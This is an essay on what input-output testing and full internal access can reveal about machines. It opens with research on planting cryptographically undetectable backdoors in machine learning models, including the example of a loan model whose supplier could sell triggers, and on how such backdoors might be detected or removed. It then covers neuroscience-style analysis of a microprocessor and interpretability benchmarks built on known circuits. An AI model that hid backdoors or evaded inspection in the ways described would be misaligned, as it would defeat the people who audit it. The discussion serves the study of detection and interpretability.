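A backdoor in a neural network lets whoever holds a secret key control the output, and it can stay hidden even from people who can read every weight. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but this reveals little about how the model handles rare inputs. If the company had planted a backdoor, it could sell applicants tiny changes to their details that guarantee a loan.

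"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a company can give any model it trains a backdoor so well hidden that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. That result applies to investigators who have only inputs and outputs. For certain training methods, the paper also proves that no efficient procedure can tell the altered model from one without a backdoor, even with access to the weights and training data. Both results concern what can be detected in a practical amount of time, and they assume that certain mathematical problems, of the kind cryptography relies on, take impossibly long to solve.

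The bank would need to know how the random numbers used in training were chosen. In the version of the attack that stays hidden even from someone with access to the weights, the company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers. The tampered numbers look random, so the bank could not detect the tampering even if the company handed them over afterwards. The bank would have to supply the numbers itself, or have several parties generate them jointly, and obtain proof that the company used them as agreed. This could work if the bank is buying only computing power, but the problem is considerably harder if the bank also relies on the company to design the training.

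Later work has narrowed the result in some ways and strengthened it in others. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on training examples. Such an attacker has to teach the model when to misbehave, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn this through the same training procedure. The argument is convincing, but it concerns working out the trigger condition, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. A bank that suspects nothing is unlikely to have a set of inputs that trigger the backdoor.

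Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, people without the key can efficiently manipulate the model more strongly than the key allows, so the key gives its owner no advantage. The paper then constructs a different backdoor for a class of deep networks with restrictions that include a fixed random first layer. Anyone with its key can change any input greatly while hardly changing the output. The resulting networks are statistically so close to networks without the backdoor that nobody could reliably tell them apart by their weights, even with unlimited computing power.

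This is possible because honest networks of the same class also contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. A backdoored network differs mainly in that somebody knows how to find them. Whether a company planted a backdoor in a particular network is therefore a fact about the network's history that nobody can reliably establish by testing the network or examining its weights.

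The bank may not need an answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Its example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face of size n but gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add x and y, one picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. With n = 10, the sum 3 + 4 and u = 5, this gives 8 and 9, which add up to 7 on the clock face. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. The majority answer over many attempts is therefore almost certainly right, even though nobody knows which sums the program gets wrong.

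Some methods for removing backdoors need only a model's inputs and outputs, so someone who can't see inside the model can sometimes remove a backdoor that someone inspecting its internals cannot find. But these methods assume a lot about the correct answers, for instance that they nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial. Addition is known to have this kind of structure, but it is much less clear whether good loan decisions do.

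### Does the machine have a memory?

Ashby's two observers, one of whom could see the hidden part Z, predicted the same behaviour equally well but disagreed about whether the box had a memory. He concluded that memory is "a relation between a system and an observer". One of his illustrations is a calculator with a magnetic tape. An operator closes a switch to magnetise a spot on the tape positively, or leaves it open to magnetise it negatively. Ten minutes later the calculator produces a 1 if the spot is positive and a 2 if it is negative. Someone who can see the tape can predict the number without knowing anything about the past, but someone who can't see it has to ask what the operator did, and will say the machine has a memory.

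The two accounts are interchangeable only as long as the tape keeps what the switch wrote. Suppose the operator closed the switch, but a stray magnet has since reversed the spot on the tape. The observer who sees the tape correctly predicts a 2, while the one who relies on the switch wrongly predicts a 1. Ashby's example rules this out by stipulating that the earlier event and the present trace always go together. In real machines, parts fail and people interfere, so an observer who can see the trace has an advantage.

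Both observers must also agree that the same input can lead to different outputs, depending on what happened earlier. Anyone can establish this by experiment, and a machine with only one state could not behave that way. Once the inputs and outputs are fixed, the minimum number of states needed to account for the behaviour is the same for everyone. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it against the train or the ground, but everyone who measures it against the ground should get the same figure.

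Ashby says that memory is "not a wholly objective property" of a system, and a page later makes the stronger claim that it is not "an objective something" which a system has or lacks. The first claim is right, because what counts as a memory and what counts as part of the present state depends on where the observer draws the boundary. The second goes too far if it means that the observer's ignorance creates the system's dependence on its past.

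The calculator's plan shows that there is a tape and what the marks on it do, which lets each observer translate the other's account. It doesn't show which mark is on the tape today, so somebody has to look at the tape or know the machine's history to find out. Ashby tells of visiting a friend whose dog rushes to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. The friend has never seen inside the dog's brain, but he can explain the behavior because he knows that a car ran the dog over six months ago.

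### When the same behaviour is enough

Many people who use machines can ignore internal differences that outside study can't settle. If a mechanical system is too massive to test, or hasn't been built yet, an engineer can find out how it will respond by assembling an electrical system that behaves the same way and reading the answer from a meter, as Ashby recommends. The internal difference between the two systems helps him. Someone replacing a relay circuit can likewise use any design that conducts under the right conditions and is fast and durable enough. A browser can work with any server that sends the right messages in the right order, whatever code produces them.

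In all these cases the user cares about the outputs over a range of inputs that has been tested or can be calculated. Ashby warns that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range, and a spring stretched too far no longer behaves like the corresponding capacitor. Matching behaviour is also not enough for anyone who wants to alter a machine, predict how it will fail or find out whether its supplier tampered with it. The officer with the defective bomb-sight could decide from its outputs alone whether to return it or scrap it, but a mechanic repairing it would need to know which of the possible wirings was in the box.

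## Does measuring every internal part show how a machine works?

Someone who opens a box can see which of the possible wirings is inside and, with enough patience, record what every part does and disable the parts one at a time. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) doubted that this would be enough to explain a machine. Researchers in his field, the study of how cells kill themselves, were publishing about 10,000 papers a year, yet they seemed to understand less as they gathered more facts. A mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

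Lazebnik imagined biologists buying a large supply of identical working radios. They sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one by one, or shoot the radios with metal particles and see what goes wrong. One researcher finds a wire whose loss silences the music. It leads to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and the two camps quarrel until somebody discovers a switch that decides which of the two matters. (They are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

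The resulting catalogue helps with repairs if a part has visibly burnt out, but not if several adjustable parts are out of tune, because that doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought engineers do better because a circuit diagram uses a standard notation and gives the relevant quantities for each part. His own radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost the diagram.

The essay is a satire in which nobody takes a measurement. Eric Jonas, a computer scientist, and Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, did the experiment on a computer chip in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Many neuroscientists believed that their main problem was a lack of data. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the resulting deadlock: nobody can test the methods of analysis without the data, or tell whether the data will be useful without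 the methods. A simulated chip avoids this problem because it supplies as much noise-free data as anyone wants, and engineers know how it works.

### The chip and the engineer's account of it

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a close variant, the 6507, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits. They used the traced circuits to build a simulation that shows the voltage on every wire and the state of 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches.

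Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours of an animal. These "behaviours" were the games starting up and running without a player. Nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, and the simulator managed only 1,000 clock cycles a second, while the real chip runs at more than a million, so ten seconds of a game took over three hours to simulate.

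Jonas and Kording borrowed three levels of analysis from the British neuroscientist David Marr to define what it would mean to understand the chip. The levels are the task a system performs, the procedure it uses, and the physical realisation of that procedure. When a chip adds 3 and 6, the task is to produce the sum. One procedure is to write the numbers in binary, as 0011 and 0110, and add them column by column from the right, carrying a 1 whenever a column overflows, which gives 1001, or 9. The realisation is a set of transistors whose voltages represent the digits. Each level does not determine the one below it, since a machine could instead add by counting, or use relays to carry out the column method.

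Engineers can connect these levels for the whole processor. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold one byte each, and an arithmetic logic unit adds or subtracts their contents. This unit contains an adder for whole bytes, made partly of adders for single digits. Those consist of logic gates, such as one whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

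The simulation already predicts what the chip will do, even after damage, but their standard is stricter than prediction. As with a trained neural network, there is still no shorter description of how the chip works.

### Wiring and damage

The first analysis used only the wiring around three registers. A statistical program grouped transistors that had similar connections at similar distances. One group contained the transistors that hold a digit from one clock tick to the next. Two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled how the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These groups correspond to real differences in function, but they don't show how the processor carries out an instruction. A neuroscientist who took them for types of cell would also be wrong, because the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

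Jonas and Kording then damaged the chip, one transistor at a time. A lesion here meant forcing a transistor permanently on, and a game counted as lost if the chip did not get far enough to draw its first picture. Lesions of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, while 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. (These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

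A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*, a conclusion that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 into the last column of an addition. Forcing it on spoils some additions and leaves others correct. If only *Donkey Kong* does one of the spoiled additions before showing its first picture, the transistor will appear necessary for *Donkey Kong* alone. Among these three games, it is, but its function is to help carry digits, and it would do the same in a payroll program.

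The list of such transistors also depends on which games the experimenter tries. Jonas and Kording had a fourth game, *Asteroids*, but left it out because it didn't reliably produce a picture. If it had worked, disabling some of the 186 transistors would probably have stopped two games. In the preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), they wrote that one might think these transistors "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is closer to what a lesion can establish.

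The results also depend on the kind of damage. Forcing a transistor on has no effect if it would already have been on whenever its state mattered, so the 1,565 harmless lesions don't show that the chip could work without those transistors. Forcing each one off might produce quite different lists.

### Recordings from every transistor

Neuroscientists often look for cells that respond to a particular feature of what an animal sees, such as an edge at a certain angle. A graph of a cell's activity against that feature is its tuning curve. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted each transistor's recent rate of switching against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, including five shown in the paper. Jonas and Kording could look up what these five do, so they knew that none was directly involved in setting the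 brightness. They suspect the tuning arose because different stages of the game differed both in brightness and in what the processor was doing.

Jonas and Kording next examined how 64 transistors switched together during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, yet the transistors did not switch independently. When the researchers shuffled the data to simulate independent transistors, the number switching at the same moment differed greatly from the original data.

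A small circuit shows how both results can hold. Suppose two input wires are each on at random half the time, independently of each other, and a third wire is on when exactly one input is on. Any two of the three wires are uncorrelated, but together they determine the third. If all three were independent, they would all be on at once an eighth of the time, but they never are. An adder computes the same function when there is no carry. Weak correlations between pairs therefore give very little evidence about whether parts are working together, and a similar pattern in real brains gives no more evidence about what the cells compute.

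Electrodes and scanners often pick up the combined activity of many neighbouring cells. To imitate such recordings, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over five regions of the chip. The averages looked much like brain signals. Each region had its own rhythms, and the strength of the fluctuations fell with frequency roughly as a power law, meaning that doubling the frequency always reduces the strength by about the same factor. Some neuroscientists take such a pattern as a sign that the brain keeps itself at a critical point between order and disorder. Jonas and Kording see little reason to believe this of a processor. They regard its rhythms as a by-product of the computation that reveals little about how information flows.

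They applied Granger causality to the same averages to try to infer which regions influence which. One region Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. The method correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. But it also reported an influence between two independent parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong*, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*.

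Errors like these are expected from a method that measures prediction. Suppose an irregular signal from memory reaches one region after one step and another region after two. The first region's past will then help predict the second, even if no signal passes between them.

In the last analysis, Jonas and Kording used all the transistors at once. They recorded 100,000 time steps of *Space Invaders* in a table of 351 million entries, then approximated the table with six patterns of activity over time and a number for how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. The approximation takes only about 621,000 numbers. Two of the patterns matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

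These matches are real, but finding them required prior knowledge of the chip. Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and presented the matches that were easiest to interpret. Someone studying a brain has no such list of signals, and someone studying the chip without its plan would have had six unexplained patterns. Even with the list, knowing that a clock exists doesn't show what the processor does at each tick.

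### Was it a fair test?

Several of the analyses produced correct statements about the chip. Jonas and Kording judged that these fell well short of the engineer's account, and it's hard to disagree, since no result identifies an adder or explains how an instruction works. But they made that judgement without fixing a scoring rule in advance. They also tested what they call the naive use of each method. No team of neuroscientists tried to work out an unfamiliar chip by choosing each experiment based on the last. The study is therefore strong evidence that these analyses don't provide an explanation by themselves, but much weaker evidence about what a resourceful investigator could do with full access. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session, Jonas said one response had been that the paper only showed he was a bad experimentalist.

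In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster describes a better experimentalist, who would set the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it behaves, do the same with a handful to recognise the logic gates, and then move on to circuits like the adder. With the wiring diagram, this experimentalist might eventually reach a description that satisfied an engineer. The testing is manageable. A gate with two inputs has four combinations to try, and an adder for two bytes and a carry has 131,072, which a computer can run through quickly.

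The difficult part is knowing which transistors to test together, because the diagram doesn't mark which ones form the adder. Jonas and Kording concede that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip had any. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes this the main lesson, arguing that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory about which structures do which jobs. Engineers have such a theory because they designed the chip around it.

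Studying larger groups of parts can help if the groups are well chosen. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that silencing face-selective units in an artificial image-processing network produced predictable failures of recognition. The correlation between how strongly the units were activated and the effect of losing them was −0.61, so activation accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in that effect. Silencing the face units in the first five layers also sharply reduced the next layer's response to faces. Tuning was a useful guide here, unlike on the chip, probably because the categories in the pictures matter to what the network does, while the brightness of the last pixel had little to do with the function of those five transistors.

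Jonas and Kording accept that bigger lesions might show roughly where a function is located. For instance, destroying the console's graphics chip would show that it handles graphics. But they deny that this amounts to understanding. Lazebnik's biologists would be a good example of why, since they knew exactly which parts their radios needed without understanding how the radios worked.

Games are also poor behaviours to test, since starting one uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording agree, and suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used games because neuroscientists can seldom get a brain to do only one thing. That is a good reason to use games in a test of neuroscience, but people studying their own machine could run one program that only adds and another that only copies bytes, then look for transistors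 whose loss breaks only the first.

Finally, a brain differs from a designed chip. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post broadly sympathetic to the experiment, raises the possibility that the brain isn't a computer at all. Brains can also recover from damage, and Jonas knows of no counterpart to this in the processor. Damage to a brain often alters a behaviour without eliminating it. Benster cites experiments in which researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of cells in young zebrafish. Some lesions weakened the fish's swimming, as expected, but one in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often.

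Jonas and Kording answer that the differences between chips and brains mostly make the chip easier to understand. It is smaller than a brain, has one kind of part and always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. A method could still work on brains if it depends on some feature that chips lack, but its users should then be able to name that feature. Jonas noticed that many colleagues accepted the criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The objection that chips differ from brains carries less weight for anyone who wants to explain an artefact, because a chip is an artefact too.

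### Which transistor affects which?

Kording later used the chip as a standard test. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first had to establish the correct answers, and they found that the wiring diagram was not enough because it lists connections without showing in which direction an effect travels. They therefore changed the state of one transistor at a time and recorded which others behaved differently during the next half-tick of the clock.

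Which transistors affected which others depended on the moment. Transistor 452 affected many others at half-tick 960 but only a few, or hardly any, at two earlier points in the same game. A single map of influences would therefore be wrong much of the time, even though the wiring is fixed. In one early stretch of *Donkey Kong*, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs of transistors had a causal link.

Wang and Kording then tested whether methods that use only recordings could identify these pairs. On *Donkey Kong*, Granger causality and plain correlation each had an average precision of 0.13. Average precision is 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one, and about 0.008 for a random ranking of these 36,000 pairs, 300 of which are true. Both methods therefore did much better than chance, but most of the pairs they ranked highest were false.

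The same results look good on another common score, which gives a pair with a true link an 87 per cent chance of having a higher correlation than a pair without one. But a true pair would still typically rank below 13 per cent of the 35,700 false pairs, or about 4,600 of them. Because false pairs are so much more numerous, even a low error rate produces far more wrong answers than correct ones.

Wang and Kording trained a neural network on examples with known answers from half of the chip's transistors, and it scored 0.48 on the other half. It did about as well on the two games it had not seen, scoring 0.44 on *Pitfall* and 0.49 on *Space Invaders*. This is a large improvement, but it requires thousands of correct answers from the same kind of system, which somebody has to obtain by intervening. Even a perfect list of influences would not show what the transistors compute.

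### Damaging several parts at once

Single lesions can mislead even about which parts matter. Suppose a machine has two pumps and either one can do all the work. Removing one pump changes nothing, so an experimenter who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither is needed. The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects this by averaging what a part adds to performance over every possible order of installing the parts. If the pumps together add 100 to performance, whichever goes in first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 50.

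In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared the two approaches on a small network that plays *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary search produced its wiring and weights. The network had 12 inputs and 6 possible actions, and scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Silencing the unit labelled 0 did almost no harm. But cutting only that unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though silencing the unit also removes that connection.

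The reason may be that a unit that has lost its self-connection goes on sending wrong signals to the others, while a silenced unit sends none. When Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, unit 0 ranked as the most important. They also found a few pairs in which a second lesion repaired the harm done by the first. They traced the most important contributions to connections through which two units inhibited themselves and each other. They had to study the network's workings separately to see this, because a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes but not what it does.

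Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors and 7.2 billion triples, so experimenters must sample them or have some idea of where to look. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) sets up a test of how well such choices work. Its network contains some pairs of parts known to be redundant and others known to work only in combination. A learning program can see the results of all 24 single lesions but only 40 of the 276 possible pairs. The experimenters withhold at least one known pair of each kind and check the program's predictions against it only after training ends.

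### Full access without a known answer

Researchers now lesion and record from many artificial networks. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) cites work in which masking key units impaired language models' performance, and suggests that similar damage could one day simulate dementia. The 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game included no special "game-playing" part, which is a reason for caution about what such damage reveals. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) uses three techniques from neuroscience to examine a network that predicts the responses of cells in a mouse's visual system.

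According to *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), researchers can use artificial networks to test whether experimental tools give meaningful insights, because they can observe and alter every part of a network. But the test also needs ground truth about how the network works, which an ordinary trained network doesn't provide.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, returned to the old console for this reason. They rebuilt it in software, and its memory and picture exactly match those of an established simulator on all 64 games they tried. Their version also allows analysis using gradients, which Jonas and Kording could not do. Many methods for explaining neural networks rely on gradients, the same kind of slopes that training uses, but calculated for the inputs instead of the weights. A digital chip has no useful gradients because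 its values jump between 0 and 1, so Maier and colleagues added smooth approximations that leave the console's behaviour unchanged.

In *Space Invaders*, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. But a straightforward gradient from the joystick to the screen was exactly zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number of columns and a tiny change in the input doesn't move it. An investigator would naturally conclude from this zero that the joystick has no effect. Once Maier and colleagues had also smoothed the position, the calculation attributed the whole effect of pushing right to the cannon, and it correctly gave opposite signs for left and right and zero for up and down.

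This was a single demonstration, and they have not yet used the console to compare methods of explanation. They spotted the false zero because anyone who has played the game knows what a joystick does. In a network whose mechanism nobody knows, researchers could easily mistake the same zero for a discovery.

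## Do interpretability methods find a mechanism that researchers built in?

The false zero on the rebuilt Atari console was easy to spot because anyone who has played *Space Invaders* knows what a joystick does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour, seldom have such a check. They look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that carry out a particular task. To test whether their methods find the right circuits, some researchers build networks around a known mechanism, either by compiling a program directly into weights or by training a network while forcing its parts to perform assigned functions.

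### A program turned into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and each layer adds to these lists in turn. Attention layers move information between positions through one or more attention heads, each of which gives every position a weighted average of what other positions hold. The layers in between, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each position separately.

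One of the programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are an x. Its first line marks each symbol with 1 if it is an x and 0 if not. The second selects, for every position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x it goes like this:

| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
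| Marks to average | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler works out how the program's variables depend on each other and which values each can take. It translates each operation into a ready-made block of weights, using an MLP for operations on a single position and an attention head for operations that combine positions. Then it assigns the blocks to layers in a workable order, gives each variable its own place in the lists, and writes out the weights. In the counting network, each list has 14 numbers, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An MLP writes the marks. An attention head then gives the selected positions equal weight, which is a third each when it computes the fraction for the third position, and writes the fraction. Two further layers do nothing and are there only because a transformer alternates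 between attention and MLP layers.

Someone who knows where the variables are can read such a network almost like the program. Real networks are much less tidy, so Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled ones as a "minimum bar". They tried to make their networks more realistic by training a single matrix to squeeze the lists into fewer numbers. They kept all other weights fixed and penalised differences between each layer's output and the original's. The counting network worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14.

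A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its mechanism changed. The original network records where each number should go by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seems to use a single value that is larger for later positions. Even this restricted kind of training made the original program unreliable for checking what interpretability methods find.

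### Training parts to play assigned roles

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, wanted to set all of a network's weights by training while keeping the known mechanism. Their method relies on interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give an example in *MIB*. To test the claim that a certain part of a network stores the carried 1 in an addition, researchers run the network on 30 + 47 and record that part's activations. They then run it on 17 + 25, but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. Since 0 + 7 carries nothing, the network should now leave out the carry and answer 32 if the claim is right. That answer is wrong for both sums, so the network is unlikely to give it unless the part does what the claim says.

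Gupta and colleagues turned this test into a training signal. They took a compiled network and a new transformer with more attention heads than the program needs. Each head and MLP that the program uses got a counterpart in the same layer of the new network, and the remaining parts got no role. The training program then draws two inputs, a base and a source, and does the following:

1. It picks a part of the compiled network and runs the base input with that part's activations taken from the source input. It makes the same swap in the counterpart and penalises any difference between the two networks' outputs.
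2. It picks a part of the new network that has no role and swaps in its activations from the source input. It penalises the network if the output is no longer the correct answer for the base input.
3. It runs the new network on the base input without any swap and penalises wrong answers.

After each step, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty and then draws new inputs. Earlier researchers had used the first and third steps. Gupta and colleagues added the second step and call the result strict interchange intervention training.

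The second step was added because parts without a role can otherwise affect the output unnoticed. For example, a network meant to compute 3x + 2 might have one part assigned to compute this and two spare parts that add x and −x to the output. The spare contributions cancel, so the network's output is always correct, and swapping the assigned part also gives the correct results. But with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping only the first spare part changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which the second step penalises.

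For their main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues trained 16 networks until each passed every swap on inputs held back from training. Parts with no role often influenced the answer when training left out the second step. When it was included, swapping such a part rarely changed the answer, and the most influential one changed only 9 per cent of answers. The collection has since grown to 86 networks.

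Calling these circuits "known" still overstates how certain they are. The second step penalises parts outside the circuit for passing on information about the input, but such a part may contribute a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by setting parts to zero. In a network that compares how many brackets have opened and closed, zeroing a typical part outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the outputs. When they held all the outside parts of the x-counting network at their average activations at once, practically no output stayed within 0.05 of its original value, although 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. These interventions can push a network into states it never normally reaches, so the results don't prove that the circuits are wrong. But they mean that the circuits are a reliable guide to the effects of swapping activations and a much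 less reliable guide to the effects of other interventions.

### How circuit-finding methods score

Most circuit-finding methods score every connection in a network by how much it matters. If researchers know the circuit, they can check how well the scores separate its connections from the others. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing gets about 0.5. If researchers don't know the circuit, they can only disable everything outside the circuit the method proposes and see whether the network behaves as before.

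One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, disabling connections one at a time and discarding those that make little difference. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A more careful version averages the gradients over several steps between two inputs. Other methods train a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while keeping its output the same.

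Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 networks. ACDC clearly outperformed a method that masks whole parts of the network, although an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had found by hand, found no clear difference between the two. The careful version of attribution patching did about as well as ACDC. The simple version did badly, perhaps because training the networks to near perfection had left the gradients very small. Such small gradients are a milder form of the problem on the console, where the gradient was exactly zero even though the joystick worked.

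Mueller and colleagues used the same kind of training to build one network with a known circuit for a much-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". They also ran the methods on ordinary language models, where they measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer a circuit reproduces. If the full model favours it by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3, and a model with every part disabled by 0, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. The distances below average the gap between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so lower is better:

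| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance on GPT-2 | Distance on Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact effect of disabling each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, simple | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, averaged over steps | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Trained mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Measuring the exact effect of each connection ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than random scores did, although it had the best result on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this method on too few examples, because it is slow, and that disabling connections one at a time can fail to predict the effect of disabling several together. The test included only one known circuit, so the 0.28 may also be partly bad luck. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)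 reports that in a later competition on the ordinary models, combining several methods helped, as did discarding parts whose effects were unstable. But the competition scored circuits by how well they kept the model's behaviour, so it cannot show that the winners found the right mechanism.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of measure to the same networks. They trained a program to recognise circuit connections on 25 networks with known circuits, then tested it on 16 others. Trained masks preserved the networks' behaviour better than this program did, but were no better at identifying the known connections. Evidently, a subset of a network can preserve its behaviour without being the circuit that the builders intended.

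The program's median AUROC was 0.946, close to the maximum of 1, but when Tan and colleagues allowed it to pick no more connections than the true circuit contains, its median precision was 0.53 and its median recall 0.46. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, a method with these scores would pick about 13 connections, of which 7 would be right, and miss the circuit's other 8. AUROC can be high despite these errors because true connections are rare, as causal links between transistors were. ACDC and simple attribution patching had slightly lower AUROCs but better precision and recall.

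Tan and colleagues also set aside 48 of the benchmark's networks as duplicates, because each had the same circuit as one of eight others at the level of detail that the benchmark scores. Many of the tasks apply a function to every number in a list, and the circuit is the same whether the function is a sine or a square root. New networks are hard to make. When Tan and colleagues trained networks on 30 more programs, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour reliably.

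### From built networks to ordinary ones

Networks trained by swapping resemble ordinary ones more than compiled networks do. On one task, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in both kinds of network with that in a normally trained network. The divergence was 0.16 for the network trained by swapping and 6.87 for the compiled one, where 0 means identical. They also removed whatever ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the loss of accuracy. Over five tasks, the pattern of loss in normally trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with that in the networks trained by swapping and 0.57 with that in the compiled ones.

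This is encouraging, but networks with a similar spread of weights can still be organised differently. Each of these networks does one small task, while a language model does thousands with the same weights. Gupta and colleagues argue that the benchmark can still rule out methods, since one that cannot find the circuit in such an easy case will not give faithful results on a large model. That is mostly right, but the tiny gradients are a reason for caution, because if simple attribution patching failed due to how these networks were trained, its failure is weak evidence about how it would do elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues likewise note that a method might rely on a property of real networks that compiled ones lack.

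Results on an ordinary network are difficult to check directly because nobody knows the correct mechanism for certain. The best-known candidate is a circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 for the task with Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues measured how often swapping each part changed the model's answer and found that some parts outside this circuit had more effect than some inside it. They left out the first-layer MLP, even though swapping it changed the answer 99.9 per cent of the time, because the researchers who found the circuit had not studied it. A method that disagrees with this circuit could therefore be right. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds that different methods recover different incomplete subsets of the circuit.

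### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Scoring a method against a built-in circuit also assumes that there is only one right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's criteria guarantee a single right answer, a property they call identifiability. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

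The researchers listed every subnetwork, or circuit, that connects the inputs to the output and ran each with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 computed the function perfectly. For each one, they looked for logic gates that its units might represent. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate (on when at least one input is on) if only 0 counts as "off", but an AND gate (on only when both inputs are on) if 1 counts as "off" too. Later units have to be interpreted consistently with that choice, but each circuit still had an average of 536 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

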